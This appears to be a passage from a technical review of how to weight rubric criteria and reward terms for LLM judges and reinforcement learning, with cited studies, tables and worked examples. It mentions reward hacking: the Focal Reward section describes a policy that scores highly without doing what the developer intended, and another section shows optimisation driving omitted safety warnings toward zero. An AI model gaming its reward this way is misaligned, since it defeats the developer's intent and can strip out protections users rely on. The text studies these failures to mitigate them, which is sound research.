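A score of 1 means the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 73%, and a score of 4 means 98%. The reward gain of a criterion is the average score of the responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. Suppose the judge gives 4 to responses with a heading and −4 to those without one, but only 1 to responses that explain a drug interaction and −1 to those that don't. The gains are 8 and 2, so an equally weighted average rewards the heading four times as much as the explanation.

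With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on PointRubric had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of 9.3. They are slightly less uneven than the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the discussion of the flat maximum. If the criteria are uncorrelated, a sum with weights this uneven still correlates at about 0.92 with the plain sum, but the two sums can rank two responses with close scores differently.

Fan and colleagues split each score into three parts,

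D_ik = a_k + Δ_k Y_ik + ε_ik,

where a_k is the average score of responses that fail criterion k, Δ_k is the reward gain, Y_ik is 1 if response i satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and ε_ik is the judge's remaining error. The difference between two responses' average scores is then exactly B + G + E, with

- B = Δ̄(S_i − S_j)/K, where S is the number of criteria a response satisfies and Δ̄ is the average gain
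- G = (1/K) Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄)(Y_ik − Y_jk), the effect of unequal gains
- E = (1/K) Σ (ε_ik − ε_jk), the effect of the judge's errors.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria: a heading (gain 8), an explanation of the interaction (gain 2) and a safe dose (gain 2). Response A gives the explanation and the dose, while B has only the heading. In a second pair, C has the heading and the explanation, while D has only the explanation, but the judge scores D's dose 3 points too high. A satisfies more criteria than B, and C more than D, so the score differences A − B and C − D should both be positive.

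| Pair | B | G | E | Difference | Difference with equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1.33 | −2.67 | 0 | −1.33 | 0.33 |
| C minus D | 1.33 | 1.33 | −1.00 | 1.67 | −0.17 |

Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain corrects the first pair but reverses the second. The judge's 3-point error was much smaller than the heading's gain of 8, but after division the error is 1.5, which is larger than the heading's new gain of 1.

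The same trade-off appeared in the data. With Mistral on PointRubric, the original scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when G was positive and 86.4% when it was negative. But equalising the gains with the true labels lowered the share of groups in perfect order. The largest fall, from 37.0% to 22.0%, came with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on RubricHub-6, a data set of 565 groups with 16 criteria each.

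Part of that fall probably comes from how Fan and colleagues equalised the gains. They kept the original scores for any criterion that all the responses in a group satisfied or all failed, because its gain couldn't be measured, while reducing the other criteria's gains to 1. With Mistral's average gain of 22, this would make the judge's errors on an unchanged criterion count about 22 times as much, relative to the other criteria, as they did before. At least one such criterion occurred in 114 of the 417 PointRubric groups and 444 of the 565 RubricHub-6 groups.

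Scores expressed as probabilities are a fairer test, because Mistral's gains on that scale already average 0.71. Equalising the gains lowered the share of groups in perfect order by between 0.9 and 5.5 percentage points across the two judges and two data sets. With yes/no scores, it changed the share by only about 0.7 points in either direction. Equal gains therefore still make continuous scores worse, but by less than the 15-point fall suggests.

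Fan and colleagues propose keeping equal weights and limiting extreme scores. They pool all the scores in a group, split them into a low and a high cluster, and limit every score to the range between the two clusters' medians. This stops one very confident judgment from outweighing several ordinary ones. With Mistral, it raised the number of groups in perfect order by 8 on PointRubric and by 7 on RubricHub-6. With Qwen, the increases were 2 and 29.

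In all these tests, the correct order is by number of satisfied criteria. This treats the criteria as equally important, so the tests measure only how well a judge's scores recover that number.

### Equal, official and fitted weights

A further experiment drops this assumption. PointRubric labels each criterion "hard" or "soft" and gives hard criteria three times the weight of soft ones. Fan and colleagues ranked the responses by their official totals, using the true labels, and tried to recover that ranking from the judges' scores with three sets of weights. They did this with five ways of turning the scores into a reward. One counts a response's wins and losses against the others on each criterion and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. The table shows the percentage of test groups whose responses were all ranked in the correct order.

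| Form of the scores | Mistral, equal | Mistral, official | Mistral, fitted | Qwen, equal | Qwen, official | Qwen, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Yes/no | 30.7 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Probability | 74.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Wins and losses | 70.6 | 70.3 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Extremes cut off | 80.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

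Compared with equal weights, the official weights helped in four of the ten settings, hurt in four and made no difference in two, even though the correct ranking was built from the official weights and a perfect judge using them would reproduce it. Tripling the weight on a criterion also triples the effect of the judge's error on the total score. For uncorrelated criteria with equal gains, the best weight on a noisy score is its true weight times the share of the score's variance that comes from real differences. If hard criteria have a true weight of 3 and a share of one third, and soft criteria have a true weight of 1 and no noise, the best weight for both is 1.

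Fitted weights can allow for this noise. They helped in nine settings and lost 0.19 percentage points in one. The size of the steps between the percentages suggests about 520 test groups, so 0.19 points is one group. The median gain was about 1 point, or five groups. If two sets of weights disagree on about 4% of the groups, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.9 points, so most of the gains, taken individually, could be due to chance. The nine gains also share test groups, so they provide much less evidence than nine separate experiments would.

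Fitted weights helped most with yes/no scores, gaining 5.2 points with Qwen, compared with at most 1.9 points for any other form of the scores. Equal weights leave many responses tied when the scores are yes/no. A tie counts as an error if one response should rank above the other, and almost any unequal weights will break it.

Fan and colleagues couldn't fit a separate weight for each criterion, so they trained a small network to predict the weights. For each response and criterion, the network receives the judge's score relative to the other responses, the probability of "Yes", and whether the criterion is hard. It averages the features it extracts across the responses, compares each criterion with the rubric average, and outputs one positive weight per criterion. It can therefore weight the criteria for a new prompt without any labels for that prompt. The M4 forecasting method described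 earlier worked in a similar way.

The network has 609 parameters, and its training groups contain only about 2,200 ranked pairs, far too few for an unrestricted fit. But training starts from equal weights, and Fan and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the penalty and the number of training steps. Stopping early keeps the weights closer to equal, which is a form of shrinkage. Fan and colleagues still warn that fitted weights are prone to overfitting. A useful comparison would fit a single parameter, the ratio of hard to soft weights. If a ratio of 1.5 did as well as the network, using the patterns in the judge's scores would not be improving the results.

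### Importance comparisons

When criteria differ greatly in importance, equal weights can rank the worse response first even if the judge makes no errors. In the example about the capital of France, minor style criteria together outweighed an essential one. Yang and colleagues give an example where overlapping criteria cause the same problem. One response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. The other is less informative but scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three nearly identical criteria.

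Their remedy, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, uses a language model to assign the weights by comparing criteria in pairs. For each pair, Yang and colleagues give the model the prompt and the whole rubric, but not the responses, and ask which criterion should count for more, or whether neither should. They ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and accept a preference only if the two answers agree.

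They put the answers into a matrix. The entry a_ij is a fixed ratio α if criterion i is more important than j, 1/α if it is less important, and 1 otherwise. The weights w satisfy

Aw = λw,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A. If all the comparisons fit together, each entry a_ij equals w_i/w_j. For a rubric with one criterion on correctness and two on style, and α = 3, the matrix is

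| | Correctness | Heading | Friendly closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heading | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Friendly closing | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The weights are 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for each of the two style criteria, so a correct answer that meets neither style criterion scores 0.6, while a wrong answer that meets both scores 0.4. With α = 2 the two would tie. With α = 3 and five style criteria, a wrong answer that met all five would win by 5/8 to 3/8. A fixed ratio therefore ensures that an essential criterion outweighs the minor ones only when there are few of them. A designer who never wants style to make up for a wrong answer needs a rule other than a weighted sum.

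Comparisons can also contradict one another. If the model ranks the first criterion above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, the three weights come out equal. Yang and colleagues detect contradictions using λ, which equals the number of criteria K when the comparisons are consistent and exceeds it otherwise. If λ exceeds K by too much, the model is shown its earlier answers and reasons and reconsiders every pair. They keep the revised matrix only if it is more consistent, though consistent judgments can still be wrong.

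This procedure takes a lot of compute. A rubric with ten criteria needs 90 comparisons for one round. With GPT-4.1 making the comparisons, it used an average of 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per example, depending on the benchmark. The same weights can then be used for any number of responses to the prompt.

### Whitening overlapping criteria

Double counting can be corrected without judging how important each criterion is. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) introduces a method that repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes redundant ones. Criteria split from the same broad one are likely to overlap, so the method also adjusts the weights for correlation, which is called whitened uniform weighting.

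Whitening turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. Adding the whitened scores with equal weights gives the original criteria unequal weights. In the standard symmetric form of whitening, these weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and **1** is a column of ones.

Suppose two of three criteria correlate at 0.9 and the third is unrelated to both, with equal variances. Equal weights give the correlated pair 67% of the weight. Whitening gives each of the two a weight of 0.73 for every 1.00 on the third, which reduces their share to 59%. If the two were a single criterion written twice, the right share would be 50%, so whitening removes about half of the double counting.

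Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, use a different formula for the same purpose. They compare every pair of responses on each criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. The weight on criterion k is proportional to

σ_k Σ (1 − ρ_kl),

where σ_k is the standard deviation of its rescaled win rates, ρ_kl is its correlation with criterion l, and the sum runs over the other criteria. In the example with three criteria, the overlapping pair would get 52% of the weight if the spreads were equal. Shen and colleagues then mix these weights with the ones assigned when the rubric was written. Policies trained with the mixture averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for the assigned weights alone. This doesn't show how equal weights would have done, and the mixture changes with every group of responses during training.

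Both methods infer overlap between criteria from the scores of sampled responses, so they are subject to estimation error. Shen and colleagues use eight responses per prompt, and a correlation estimated from eight independent responses has a standard error of nearly 0.4 when the true correlation is zero. With 16 criteria and eight responses, the covariance matrix can't be inverted without some adjustment. Weights based on correlations need no preference votes, but they still depend on which responses are sampled.

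The other drawback is that criteria can be correlated without overlapping. Good medical answers tend to give the correct dose and warn about interactions, because a knowledgeable writer does both. Reducing the weight on these two criteria because they are correlated would be a mistake if a patient needs both pieces of information.

### Results on preference pairs and in training

Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six benchmarks of human preferences or objectively labelled pairs. All the methods used the same rubrics and the same yes/no judgments of whether each response satisfied each criterion, so only the weights differed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the better response got the higher score, with half credit for ties. "Assigned directly" means a language model set all the weights at once.

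| Benchmark | Equal | Assigned directly | Whitened | Importance comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |
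| **Average** | 73.0 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 |

Weights that a model assigned directly were hardly better than equal weights overall, and were worse on two benchmarks. Assigning coarse importance levels worked better, and two methods that did this averaged about 74.5%. Asking a model for exact weights seems to add noise that cancels most of the benefit of its knowledge, as noise in the experts' implicit weights did in Dawes's data.

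Importance comparisons beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. (Yang and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 5.79%", which is a relative gain equal to 4.2 points.) Whitening achieved 1.7 of those 2.6 points without information about importance, so double counting may cause much of the harm from equal weights. But the two remedies aren't fully separate, because the model is also instructed to treat duplicates as less important when it makes the importance comparisons.

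Some of the individual gains rest on few pairs. The accuracies on ResearchQA differ by multiples of about 0.3 points, which suggests roughly 170 pairs, with ties given half credit. The 2.9-point gain there is equivalent to five more correct pairs. Yang and colleagues also chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which favours their method. This probably helped only a little, since every α of 2 or more that they tested gave a higher average than whitening on the four benchmarks where they varied it.

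The gain depended on which model checked the criteria. With four other models in that role, the average gain over equal weights ranged from 1.0 to 2.3 points. Across all five models and six benchmarks, importance comparisons scored lower than equal weights in only one of 30 cases, by 0.3 points.

Yang and colleagues also trained three policies with each set of weights, using prompts from real conversations. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat the reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length.

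| Policy | Before training | Equal | Whitened | Importance comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

Equal weights improved every policy, but the other weights improved them more. Importance comparisons also gave the best result in nearly every case on two other benchmarks. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the table, because GPT-4.1 both made the importance comparisons and judged the trained policies. A policy that learned GPT-4.1's priorities would do well even if people had different priorities. GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria during training, and it was the model for which the weights had made the least difference on preference pairs.

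### Fitting weights to past attempts at one task

Developers can fit weights for a single prompt if they can easily label many responses to it. This is possible for programming tasks, because an agent can attempt the same task repeatedly and tests show which attempts succeeded. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this approach on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems with tests. They wanted to score unfinished attempts so that an agent could learn without completing every one.

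For each task, GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier attempts with their test results and wrote a rubric with initial weights. A criterion might reward an agent for reproducing the bug before editing the code. A judge scored the unfinished attempts from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Yao and colleagues observed that the initial weights were often too high for secondary behaviour and too low for the main cause of failure. They therefore searched for the weights that put the most pairs of attempts in the same order as the test results.

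The search had several safeguards against fitting noise. At most six criteria could have a weight above zero, and each of those weights had to be between 0.5 and 5. Yao and colleagues also made 200 altered copies of the judge's scores, in which each score had a 10% chance of dropping one level and a 10% chance of rising one level. They chose the weights that did best on average over these copies. In an ordinary regression, adding noise to the inputs has much the same effect as a ridge penalty.

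The weights were fitted on 13,639 pairs from at most 500 tasks, an average of at least 27 pairs per task. On 3,410 held-out pairs, accuracy rose from 66.4% with the initial weights to 72.9% with the fitted ones. The criteria and the judge's scores stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the weights.

However, Yao and colleagues split the pairs at random, so the same attempts appeared in both the training and held-out pairs. Suppose four of eight attempts at a task succeeded. They form 16 pairs of a success and a failure, with each attempt in four of them. Holding out a fifth of the pairs still leaves each attempt in about three training pairs, so the search for weights has already used its scores and result. Weights that fit a chance pattern in one attempt's scores can therefore also do well on the held-out pairs. Holding out whole attempts would be a better test.

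When the rubrics scored new attempts during training, agreement with the tests fell from 72.9% to an average of 60.9% over 21,938 pairs. It varied between 53.9% and 70.1% as training went on. Overfitting could explain part of the drop, but the agent was also changing, so its attempts no longer resembled the ones used for fitting.

The 6.5-point gain is over weights assigned by a language model, and such weights were barely better than equal ones in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Equal weights might have recovered some of the gain without fitting. Yao and colleagues list equal-weight combinations among the possible starting points for their search, so they could test this on the same held-out pairs with little extra work.

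## Equal and unequal weights once a policy is trained on the reward

A policy changes during training, so its reward soon has to rank responses unlike those used to test the weights. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, agreement between the rubrics and the tests fell by 12 percentage points when the rubrics scored new attempts. The flat maximum offers little protection here, because it holds only while the terms stay positively correlated.

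Existing responses often score well or badly on several reward terms at once, because some writers are more capable and some prompts are easier. Early in training, a policy can also improve on every term together. Once it has made those improvements, it can raise one term only by lowering another, and the weights determine which one it lowers.

Suppose people's true weights are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for clarity, but a developer gives each term 0.5. If the terms have equal spread and correlate at 0.6 in existing responses, the two weighted sums correlate at 0.96, so a test on those responses would find little wrong with equal weights. The policy can then move from its starting point to either of two styles:

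| Responses | Accuracy | Clarity | Equal-weight reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Accurate style | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Clear style | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Equal weights favour the clear style. Training raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.65 but makes the responses worse.

The size of the weight errors limits the damage. Let w be the true weights and v the weights used in training, and let x and y be the best available responses under w and v. Since y scores at least as high as x under v,

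w·x − w·y ≤ (w − v)·(x − y).

In the example, the weight errors are 0.3 and −0.3, and the two styles differ by 0.4 and −0.5, so the loss can be at most 0.27. The actual loss is 0.22. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the loss is never more than the sum of the absolute weight errors. Small weight errors therefore do limited harm, as long as the terms are measured correctly and training finds the best response.

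### Attributes left out of the reward

Omitting a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and the harm has no limit if the term's value can fall without limit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who values several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a reward that covers only some of them. It derives the conditions under which continued optimisation makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. The optimiser keeps shifting resources away from an omitted attribute because anything used for it could raise an included one instead.

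Suppose a model has 300 words for a medical answer consisting of an explanation, advice and warnings, and each part is worth the natural logarithm of its length in words. The reward gives equal weight to the explanation and the advice but omits the warnings.

| Explanation | Advice | Warnings | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 40 words | 220 words | 7.4 | 12.8 |
| 100 words | 100 words | 100 words | 9.2 | 13.8 |
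| 149 words | 149 words | 2 words | 10.0 | 10.7 |

The true value rises at first, because the early answers had too many warnings, and then falls. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward won't notice when the true value starts to fall. Doubling the weight on the explanation would give it about twice as many words as the advice, but the warnings would still disappear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by using a reward that refers to all the attributes or by revising the reward during optimisation.

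Equal weights keep a small or biased sample from effectively removing a listed term by giving it a weight near zero, as happened to criticism in REMOR-H. They can't add a term that nobody listed, and they don't guarantee that the policy will keep every listed term high. In the two-style example, accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.5 even though it had half the weight.

### Equal weights against 3:1:1

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) compares policies trained with equal and unequal weights. The policies turn a written description of a business process into a diagram in a standard notation. Software scores each diagram from 0 to 1 on three terms. Syntax is the average of 16 checks on the notation's rules, readability is the average of 15 measures of complexity, and fidelity is the average of seven measures of similarity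 to a reference diagram. An invalid diagram gets a reward of −1.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B were first trained to imitate 1,552 example diagrams. Each model was then trained by reinforcement learning on a reward that combined syntax, readability and fidelity. The weights were either equal or three fifths on one term and one fifth on each of the others. The table lists the weights in that order, with the average scores of the valid diagrams for 105 new descriptions.

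| Model and weights | Syntax | Readability | Fidelity | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, imitation only | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, 1:1:1 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, 3:1:1 | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama, 1:3:1 | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, 1:1:3 | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, imitation only | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen, 1:1:1 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
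| Qwen, 3:1:1 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, 1:3:1 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen, 1:1:3 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

On Llama, each unequal weighting scored lower than equal weights on the term it emphasised. The worst case was syntax, which fell to 0.662 when it had three fifths of the weight. On Qwen, extra weight on readability raised readability by 0.023 and also raised fidelity, but it lowered syntax by 0.079. Extra weight on syntax left syntax about the same, and extra weight on fidelity lowered fidelity.

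On Llama, training with the 3:1:1 weights missed a much higher reward. Applying those weights to the average scores gives 0.68 for the policy trained with them and 0.86 for the policy trained with equal weights. In the two-style example, by contrast, training found the response with the highest reward, but the reward was wrong. The Llama results are therefore better evidence of which rewards were easy to optimise than of which weights best describe a good diagram.

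Rombach and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the training signal may be noisy if the four diagrams the algorithm compares for each description hardly differ on syntax, the dominant term. But if all four tie on syntax, the other terms determine their order whatever the weight on syntax, and if they differ slightly, the differences are real because the checks are deterministic. The second is that all three terms depend on the same diagram, so a change that improves one can disrupt the others. This explains the losses on the other terms better than the fall in syntax itself.

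Chance is another possible cause, because each setting had only one training run. The reported p-values, many below 0.001, show that two trained models perform differently on the test descriptions, but they don't account for variation between runs with the same weights. Rombach and colleagues happened to train Llama twice with mathematically identical equal-weight rewards, and the syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869.

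The paper's claim that equal weighting "consistently outperforms targeted weighting" is too strong, although equal weights were a good choice for Llama after imitation. Runs that skipped the imitation stage give further reason to doubt the claim. One equal-weight run on Llama scored 0.664 on syntax, 0.885 on readability and 0.546 on fidelity, almost the same as the failed 3:1:1 run, while a mathematically identical run reached 0.839 on syntax. The 1:1:3 weights beat the failed equal-weight run on all three terms, with 0.867, 0.935 and 0.588.

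Equal weights also failed on Qwen when invalid diagrams received a reward of 0 instead of −1. The policy settled on one simple template for almost every description. Syntax was 0.750 with a standard deviation of only 0.002, and readability was 0.964. The three terms averaged 0.75, below the 0.79 reached with the −1 penalty, so training had again missed a higher reward.

### Normalising each reward separately

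Rombach and colleagues add the three scores, then normalise the total among the four diagrams. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each term before adding them. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use that method in *JudgePanel*. They standardise each term among the responses to the same prompt, add the results with the chosen weights, and normalise the total again over the whole batch of prompts.

Suppose two prompts have two responses each, and each response gets 0 or 1 for correctness and for format. On the first prompt, both responses are incorrect and only one has the right format. On the second, one response meets both requirements and the other meets neither. If the developer adds the scores before normalising, the better response gets +1 on both prompts. If the developer normalises each term separately, the better response gets +1 on the first prompt and +2 on the second. The final normalisation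 over the batch turns these into 0.63 and 1.26, so meeting both requirements still earns twice as much credit as meeting only the format requirement.

Qian and colleagues trained a policy with 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of responses. It writes out a discussion between several evaluators and then gives a verdict. With fixed weights, separate normalisation raised its accuracy from 87.5% to 89.7% on RewardBench and from 84.0% to 85.0% on RM-Bench.

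Separate normalisation also changes the trade-off between terms from prompt to prompt. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 among the responses to one prompt and clarity has one of 0.1, a gain of 0.1 in clarity counts as much as a gain of 0.4 in accuracy. On another prompt the spreads may be reversed. The method therefore doesn't suit weights that express a fixed trade-off, like the hospital's in the earlier example.

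### Weights that follow training progress

Several methods change the weights while the policy trains. They don't use preference votes to set the weights, so the changes are not estimates of what people value. A term can gain weight because its score is still low, even if people care little about it.

Qian and colleagues give each term a target and compare it with the average score in the current batch. If the gap is δ and the current weight is w, they first calculate

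w̃ = w(1 + αδ),

where α is 0.5 when the score is below its target and 0.1 when it is above. The new weight is 0.3w + 0.7w̃, within set limits. They repeat this every five training steps.

The judge's reward has four terms: a correct outcome, a useful discussion, efficient use of discussion, and the required format. The outcome term starts with a weight of 5 and has a target of 0.95. If its average score is 0.65, δ (the target minus the average) is 0.30 and the weight rises to 5.53. The format term starts with a weight of 2 and has a target of 0.99. If every response has the right format, δ is −0.01 and the weight falls only to 1.999. The format term therefore loses influence mainly because the other weights grow.

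The outcome weight can't exceed 10, and the discussion weight, which starts at 2, can't exceed 4. If both scores stay well below their targets, both weights rise to these limits, and their ratio returns to its starting value of 5:2.

With separate normalisation, the changing weights raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. Qian and colleagues don't state which fixed weights they used for comparison, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with equal weights.

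In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) included equal weights when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with reward terms for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their method uses each term's gradient, the direction to move the policy's parameters to raise that term fastest. A term's signal I is the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients, so it is large if the gradient is steep or if a step that helps this term also helps the others. The method multiplies each weight by exp(ηI/μ), where η and μ control how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

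For example, suppose three terms start with equal weights and their values of ηI/μ are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The new weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. A term that conflicts with the others loses weight, even if people value it highly.

The table compares equal weights with this method under three training algorithms. Each figure is an average over the saved versions of the policy, excluding any that another version from the same run beat on every term.

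| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Adjusted | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Equal | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
| REINFORCE | Adjusted | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Equal | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Adjusted | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

Adjusted weights did at least as well as equal weights on every measure. Lu and colleagues also tried two other sets of fixed weights, one with half the weight on accuracy and one with a quarter. With GRPO, these gave accuracies of 0.836 and 0.835, almost the same as with equal weights. For this model and these terms, moderate changes to fixed weights made little difference even after training.

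The weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2 during training, yet the responses became shorter than with equal weights. Lu and colleagues explain that the policy learned conciseness quickly and then needed less weight on it to stay concise. The final weight of 0.2 is therefore not evidence that users care less about length than about accuracy.

Part of the gain could come from the other training settings. In a separate experiment with a constant learning rate, equal weights under GRPO gave an accuracy of 0.832 and a length of 687 tokens, close to the results for adjusted weights in the table. Another adaptive method, PAMA, which Lu and colleagues had to reimplement, reached an accuracy of 0.38 at best. Lu and colleagues' own methods brought limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers were less accurate, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy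 to give up for brevity.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to rubrics written for individual prompts. The paper starts from a form of reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. As in the example about the capital of France, this can happen even if every criterion's score is correct. One prompt, for instance, asked for first-person role play. With fixed weights, a fluent and detailed response that wasn't in the first person still ranked highly because it did well on the broader criteria.

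Huang and colleagues use the scores of several responses to a prompt to estimate P, how nearly each criterion is satisfied on a scale from 0 to 1. Responses with higher rewards count for more in the estimate. Huang and colleagues then multiply each criterion's weight by about (1 − P)² and rescale the weights to keep their total the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have P values of 0.9 and 0.5, their shares become 4% and 96%.

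They trained policies with equal weights and with weights assigned by GPT-4o, each with and without this adjustment. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks.

| Policy | Equal | Assigned | Equal, adjusted | Assigned, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.5 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 68.9 |

Equal and assigned weights differed by less than one point, much as they did on preference pairs in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Adjusting the weights during training added 1.3 to 2.5 points. For the smallest policy, Huang and colleagues also calculated the adjusted weights at the start and then kept them fixed. The policy averaged 46.0 on four general benchmarks with these fixed weights, 46.1 with equal weights, and 48.6 with weights that kept changing. The benefit therefore came from updating the weights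 as the policy progressed.

A criterion can also have a low score because the judge measures it badly or because the policy can't satisfy it. Both methods that react to low scores would then increase the weight on a criterion that offers little useful guidance. They could also shift effort from correct doses to light humour because the policy is bad at jokes. JudgePanel's limits on the weights reduce this risk, and developers can leave out criteria that aren't worth improving.

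### Constraints in place of weights

A developer who wants a minimum level of safety can state it as a constraint instead of searching for a weight that produces it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model R on people's votes about which response was more helpful, and a cost model C on votes about which was more harmful. Since votes don't provide a zero point, they also used labels that marked each response as safe or harmful. These put the boundary between the two at zero, with harmful responses above it.

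For comparison, they also trained policies with fixed weights, using the reward

R − νC

and seven values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest values improved one quality at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the improvements were still smaller than with the constraint. The value ν = 1 looks like equal weighting, but R and C came from separately trained models with no common scale, so it has no special claim to be neutral.

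The constrained method maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a threshold. It replaces ν with a multiplier λ, which rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the policy meets the constraint. When λ settles, the policy is again training on a weighted sum, and a developer who had guessed that weight in advance might have done about as well. Testing seven values of ν, none of them between 2 and 5, can't rule this out. With the constraint, the developer doesn't have to guess the weight, and the weight can change as the policy becomes safer.

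After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The constraint accounts for only part of this drop, because each round also used new votes, and the later rounds added new prompts from researchers who tried to provoke harmful answers.

Constraints can also select responses that no fixed weights would. Suppose a policy can write in three styles, with accuracy and clarity scores of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.45 and 0.45. Under any weights that add up to one, at least one of the lopsided styles scores 0.5 or more, so the balanced style, which scores 0.45, is never the best. If the developer instead maximises accuracy and requires every response to score at least 0.4 on clarity, the balanced style is the best.

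A constraint on the average is weaker than one on every response. The policy could use the accurate but unclear style for 62.5% of its responses and the clear but inaccurate style for the rest. Its average clarity would be 0.4 and its average accuracy 0.6, which beats the balanced style, although no single response would be good on both terms. Dai and colleagues started by requiring every response to be safe, but replaced this with a constraint on the average because the stricter version is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so a policy can meet a threshold of zero and still produce a very harmful response.

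## What decides whether fitted weights beat equal ones

Equal weights beat fitted weights in some of the comparisons in psychology, finance, forecasting and reward modelling, and lost in others. The table lists the main cases, with a dash where the published comparison does not give the correlation between the terms.

| Case | Weights | Observations | Correlation between terms | Known signs | Common scale | Policy trained | Better weights |
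|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 11 | 861 patients | – | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted |
| Graduate grades | 10 | 90 students | – | Yes | Yes | No | Equal, narrowly |
| Faculty ratings | 3 | 111 students | – | Yes | Yes | No | Equal |
| Twenty data sets with yes/no cues | 3–19 | 11–395 objects | Varies | No | Yes | No | Equal, narrowly |
| Share portfolios | 3–24 | 120 months | Mostly positive | Presumed | Yes | No | Equal |
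| Two simulated forecasts | 2 | 30 periods | 0.5–0.8 | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted if one forecast is much more accurate |
| REMOR | 9 | 130 votes | – | Presumed | No | Yes | Equal, in the researchers' opinion |
| LMUnit, one set | 8 | 1,490 pairs | – | Presumed | Yes | No | Fitted |
| LMUnit, a set per section | 32 | 1,490 pairs | – | Presumed | Yes | No | Fitted |
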